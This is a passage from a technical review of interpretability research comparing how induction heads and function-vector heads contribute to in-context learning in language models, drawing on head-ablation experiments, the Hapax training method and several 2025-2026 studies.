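InternLM's results are mixed. Its accuracy fell by 18.4 points on RTE and 14.2 on ETHOS, but by only 3.0 on WIC, where it started at 57.2%, and by 0.7 on SST-2. Arbitrary labels were a better test on BoolQ, because ordinary examples gave InternLM no benefit there and the first measure could not detect any loss. With "Foo" and "Bar" as labels, the model lost 10.6 points at 1% and 17.1 at 3%. The small drop on SST-2 is harder to explain, since both models started at 94% and removing the top 1% of heads greatly reduced the other model's accuracy. InternLM must have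 another way of connecting reviews to labels, perhaps through heads with lower scores, but the paper does not identify it.

### What the models lose

Removing induction heads mainly damaged the models' ability to learn from examples and did much less harm to their general ability. A generally damaged model should also do worse without examples, and in most cases the models did not. On SUBJ, InternLM's zero-shot accuracy rose from 61.1% to 61.6% with 1% of heads removed, while its ten-shot accuracy fell by 7.9 points. In Llama, ten-shot accuracy fell more than zero-shot accuracy in every task except ETHOS, though in BoolQ the difference was only 0.3 points.

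Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. Llama's zero-shot scores on SUBJ and WIC were already near chance, at 52.6% and 51.4%, so the ablation could hardly have lowered them. On RTE, where scores had room to fall, zero-shot accuracy fell by 3.9 points, more than half as much as ten-shot accuracy. In Llama, random removal affected ten-shot accuracy more than zero-shot accuracy on ETHOS, SUBJ and WIC, although Crosbie and Shutova write that it does not. The best evidence is again SST-2 in Llama. With induction heads removed, the model still classified 92.8% of reviews correctly without examples, so it could evidently still judge sentiment, but its accuracy was only 70.7% when it had to learn from examples what the labels "Foo" and "Bar" meant.

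Learning from examples itself involves at least two things: recognising which words are permitted as answers, and working out which answer goes with which input. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, tried to find separate heads for each, mainly in Llama-3-8B. Every possible output token has a vector, and a head makes a token more likely when its output points in that direction. For a task with two labels, with $h$ for the head's output at the final position, $w_{\text{right}}$ and $w_{\text{wrong}}$ for the vectors of the labels, and $P$ for projection onto the plane that contains both, their two scores are:

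$$\text{recognition} = \lVert P h \rVert, \qquad \text{mapping} = \frac{h^{\top}(w_{\text{right}} - w_{\text{wrong}})}{\lVert P h \rVert}$$

A head with a high recognition score has a strong output in the directions of the labels, whichever one is correct, while a head with a high mapping score has a stronger output in the direction of the correct label than in that of the wrong one.

Induction heads resembled the recognition heads. The top 10% of induction heads ranked, on average, at about the top 20% for recognition but only at about the top 50% for mapping, the rank expected of randomly chosen heads. Yang and colleagues then removed the top 3% of each kind, using eight examples and seven datasets that included SUBJ, SST-2 and RTE. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were permitted labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing induction heads had a similar effect,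 so most of the lost accuracy came from the model giving answers that were not permitted labels.

This explanation cannot account for all of the drop in accuracy that Crosbie and Shutova found. Yang and colleagues allowed any word as the answer, whereas Crosbie and Shutova compared only the permitted labels, so a model is not penalised in their tests for favouring some other word. Llama's accuracy on SST-2 could fall to 70.7% only if the wrong label became more probable than the right one for many reviews. Removing the heads must therefore also disturb the choice between labels, either directly or by leaving the model so little information about the labels that it chooses by some unrelated preference.

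Yang and colleagues' results with arbitrary labels also fit poorly with the idea that induction heads are a subset of the recognition heads. When they replaced the labels in the examples with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1", removing the recognition heads had little effect. In Crosbie and Shutova's experiments, removing induction heads had its largest effects when the labels were arbitrary. A likely reason is that the recognition heads favour words related to the original labels, whereas an induction head can copy whatever label the prompt contains.

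Crosbie and Shutova did not run attention knockout on the language benchmarks, so it is still unclear whether the heads copy labels in these tasks. Copying suits these benchmarks, where the correct answer is always a word in the examples, better than it suits tasks where the model must get the answer from elsewhere. Yin and Steinhardt later found that removing induction heads has only a limited effect on few-shot accuracy across 12 models.

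## The challenge from function-vector heads, 2025 to 2026

In February 2025, Yin and Steinhardt, of the University of California, Berkeley, argued that few-shot learning depends mainly on function-vector heads rather than induction heads. The output of a function-vector head carries a compact representation of the task shown in the examples, such as "name the capital". Their result is directly relevant to Crosbie and Shutova's because both pairs of researchers disabled heads and measured few-shot accuracy.

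### Scoring function-vector heads

Suppose a prompt pairs Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, then ends with Egypt. An induction head can only raise the score of something already in the prompt, so it cannot raise the score of Cairo. A function-vector head can help because its output represents the relation between countries and capitals, which the rest of the model can apply to Egypt.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced the idea, extracts this representation by averaging the output of each such head over many prompts for the same task, then summing the averages. Adding the resulting vector to the model's internal state can make the model perform the task without useful examples. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) reports that each example contributes a small task signal and that the overall representation is roughly the sum of these signals.

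To score a head, Yin and Steinhardt average its output over correct prompts for a task. They then shuffle the answers among the examples, so that Greece might come with Beijing, which makes the model less likely to answer the final question correctly. Finally, they replace the head's output on the shuffled prompt with its average from the correct prompts and measure how far the right answer recovers:

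$$\bar a^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a(p), \qquad S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $a(p)$ is the head's output on prompt $p$, $P_t$ is the set of correct prompts for task $t$, $\tilde p$ is a shuffled prompt, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer $y$. The head's final score is the average over 100 prompts per task and over all tasks. Shuffling preserves the format and the set of possible answers, so a high score mainly indicates that the head carries information about which answer goes with which input.

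The function-vector score directly measures how much a head's output changes the answers to few-shot prompts, while the prefix-matching score does not. Removing the top function-vector heads should therefore reduce few-shot accuracy more than removing the top prefix-matching heads, because they were chosen for a similar effect. Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks for scoring and evaluation, which guards against choosing heads that matter only for particular tasks but does not remove this general advantage.

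### Ablations in 12 models

Yin and Steinhardt tested seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads and measured accuracy on 19 language tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

They first removed the highest-scoring heads of each kind. Removing induction heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads, which agrees with Crosbie and Shutova. Removing function-vector heads hurt accuracy even more, and the difference was larger in larger models. As they removed more heads, the two effects converged, possibly because the two sets overlapped more.

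Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment with what they call exclusion. When removing induction heads, they spared any that also ranked in the top 2% for function vectors and took the next heads on the list instead. In models above 1 billion parameters, this harmed accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top 2% of induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The two kinds of head mattered about equally only in the smallest model. The version they published in July 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, has the same main finding.

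Heads' induction scores and function-vector scores are correlated, and earlier ablations had not controlled for this. In most of the models, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked similarly for function vectors. In a model with 1,024 heads, such as Llama-3-8B, that is roughly 50th to 100th place. An experiment that removes many induction heads will therefore also remove some strong function-vector heads, and their removal could be what impairs in-context learning.

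This explanation is more convincing for large ablations than for small ones. The top 2% of each kind had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by only 5 to 15% in the others. Where there is no overlap, sparing the top function-vector heads makes no difference until more than 2% of heads are removed. But Crosbie and Shutova found large effects after removing only 1%. The overlap can account for those effects only if the top ten or so induction heads in Llama-3-8B, or the top 23 in InternLM2-20B, include strong function-vector heads. Crosbie and Shutova scored heads only for prefix matching, so their results don't show whether this is the case.

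Yin and Steinhardt think earlier work reached a different conclusion mainly because it used a different measure. In their models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, the opposite of the result for accuracy. This helps explain the conflict with Anthropic's hypothesis, but not the conflict with Crosbie and Shutova, who also measured accuracy.

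### From induction head to function-vector head

Some function-vector heads begin as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through eight saved stages of training in the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had high induction scores early on, which declined as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the other direction.

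Yin and Steinhardt suggest two explanations. The first is that induction is an early version of the function-vector mechanism, or a possible "stepping stone" to it, as their plain-language summary puts it. This fits the order in which the heads appear, but it doesn't account for the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. The second is that function-vector heads combine induction with something else, and that their induction scores fall as they attend to a wider range of tokens. If induction were a necessary part of the combination, function-vector heads with low induction scores should matter less, but removing them still did considerable harm.

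Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, and long before function-vector heads did. Induction may therefore have caused the first gains, even if a trained model relies mostly on function vectors. As with Anthropic's original hypothesis, timing alone can't establish this.

### Differences in models and tasks

The two sets of findings conflict less than they appear to. Crosbie and Shutova call induction heads "an essential mechanism", which allows for other mechanisms to contribute. Yin and Steinhardt did not test Llama-3-8B or InternLM2-20B. The closest model in their study was Llama 2 7B, which had unusually low function-vector scores. They suggest its architecture may be the reason, but did not test this.

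Models also differ in how readily they copy. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, gave 17 models prompts that defined made-up word endings. Copying the most similar example led to a different answer from applying the definitions. Six models strongly preferred the copied answer and eight the correct one. Size did not explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the definitions. Results from Pythia models, which made up most of Yin and Steinhardt's sample, may therefore not hold for newer models.

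The difference in tasks may matter even more. Researchers distinguish extractive tasks, whose answer appears in the prompt (picking the first word from a list), from abstractive tasks, whose answer does not (naming Egypt's capital after seeing other countries and their capitals). Crosbie and Shutova's "Foo" and "Bar" tasks resemble extractive tasks because the correct label is always in the examples, which may favour induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt used mostly different tasks, many of which require the model to supply a word that isn't in the prompt.

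### Training a model without credit for copying

A more direct way to find out whether abstractive learning depends on induction is to train a model that hardly learns to copy. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, did this with a 1-billion-parameter model. They first posted the paper in November 2025 and later revised it. Training normally rewards a model for predicting every token. Their method, Hapax, ignores any token that an induction head could have predicted:

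$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{t \in U} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The set $U$ contains only the positions where the pair $(x_{t-1}, x_t)$ has not occurred earlier in the text. If "vintage cars" has already appeared, for example, a correct prediction of "cars" after a second "vintage" does not count. This restriction excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens.

The method reduced copying: accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than in an ordinary model trained on the same text. Only one of the 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. To check that this was not due only to less training, Şahin and colleagues trained a control model while ignoring the same number of tokens at random. After 5,000 steps, this control model repeated random tokens with 93.5% accuracy, almost the same as the ordinary model, compared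 with 13.3% for the Hapax model.

Abstractive learning persisted. Şahin and colleagues tested 34 tasks with five examples each, first choosing the examples freely and then excluding any that had the same answer as the question. The exclusion matters because several abstractive tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

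| Tasks | Ordinary model | Hapax model | Ordinary, answer kept out | Hapax, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |
| Letters and spelling (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentence-level classification (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |

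The last row supports the idea that classification favours copying. The ordinary model judged a text's sentiment correctly 64.6% of the time, but only 2.7% of the time when none of the examples had the right label. The Hapax model scored 17.4% and 36.8% respectively. Correct classification in an ordinary model of this size therefore depends heavily on reusing a label from the prompt. Crosbie and Shutova found their largest effects in tasks of this kind.

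These numbers probably exaggerate the difference, because Hapax actively discourages copying as well as not rewarding it. At the positions that still count in training, the correct token is never one that followed the same token earlier, so copying is always wrong there and the model learns to avoid it. In the repetition test, six of the Hapax model's ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores made the correct token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model. Avoiding copying lowers accuracy when the examples contain the right label and raises it when they contain only wrong answers. The higher score of 22.1% may therefore reflect less copying of wrong answers rather than better abstraction.

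Hapax also removes the incentive only for literal copying, not for the fuzzy matching in Anthropic's hypothesis. Şahin and colleagues tested a stricter version that also ignored repetitions of similar tokens, such as "National" with and without a space before it. Average accuracy on the abstractive tasks fell to 10.9%, or 12.8% with the answer kept out of the examples. They point out that this version ignores 52.5% of the training tokens, and so loses much that is unrelated to copying. The experiment can't show whether accuracy fell because of that loss or because fuzzy matching helps with abstractive tasks.

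Function-vector heads still formed in the Hapax model, and removing them harmed abstractive learning more than removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. Function-vector heads therefore do not need the usual sudden appearance of many strong induction heads, which weakens the stepping-stone idea. Ordinary models may still use the induction circuit, however. Disabling just two previous-token heads, which supply induction heads with their input, reduced the ordinary model's accuracy almost to zero, while the Hapax model was less sensitive. This is only indirect evidence, because previous-token heads have other uses too. The main results come from one training run per method, though additional runs and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

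### Two ablation studies from 2026

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (October 2026), Kapl, Maile and colleagues repeated the ablation with exclusion in three newly trained models of the 3-billion-parameter class. One was an ordinary model with 36 layers. The second, "grown" model started with four layers and reached 36 by repeatedly duplicating some of them during training. The third, "looped" model had 28 distinct layers but ran eight of them twice.

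Kapl and colleagues found that removing function-vector heads harmed few-shot performance more than removing induction heads in all three models. This supports Yin and Steinhardt with evidence from another team and from models that, like Llama-3-8B, share keys and values among heads. But the importance of induction heads also depended on how the model was built. Removing larger fractions of them reduced few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one.

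A likely reason is that the grown model contains copies of the same heads. Ten of its 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four-layer network. Copies of the same head may be able to perform the same function, in which case removing a few would do little damage. However, Kapl and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the differences between models could be due to chance.

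Their method may also underestimate induction heads. In the few-shot tests, they disabled heads only at the end of the prompt and while the model was writing its answer, so an induction head could still act earlier in the prompt, for instance by carrying information from one example to the next. Crosbie and Shutova disabled heads throughout the prompt, a broader test of their contribution.

Ordered recall is at the opposite extreme from naming capitals because it consists entirely of copying. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues adapted Crosbie and Shutova's ablation to this task in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (April 2026). Each prompt contained ten lists of 14 letters. Each of the first nine was followed by an exact repetition, and the model had to repeat the tenth. The researchers measured how often the model followed a recalled letter with the next letter in the list.

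For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this probability was 0.98 with all heads intact. It fell to 0.28 when Bajaj and colleagues disabled the top 50 induction heads, about 5% of the total, but only to 0.90 when they disabled 50 random heads. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probability fell from 0.97 to zero with the top 50 induction heads disabled and stayed near 1 with 50 random heads disabled.

The results were less clear when other numbers of heads were removed. With 25 removed, the base version of Llama did slightly worse without random heads (0.46) than without induction heads (0.54). With 100 removed, random ablation was nearly as harmful as induction ablation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and more harmful in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Bajaj and colleagues also did not match the random heads by layer or exclude function-vector heads from ablation, so their controls were weaker than the earlier studies'. They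 limit their conclusion to ordered recall and note that function vectors may matter more in abstractive settings.
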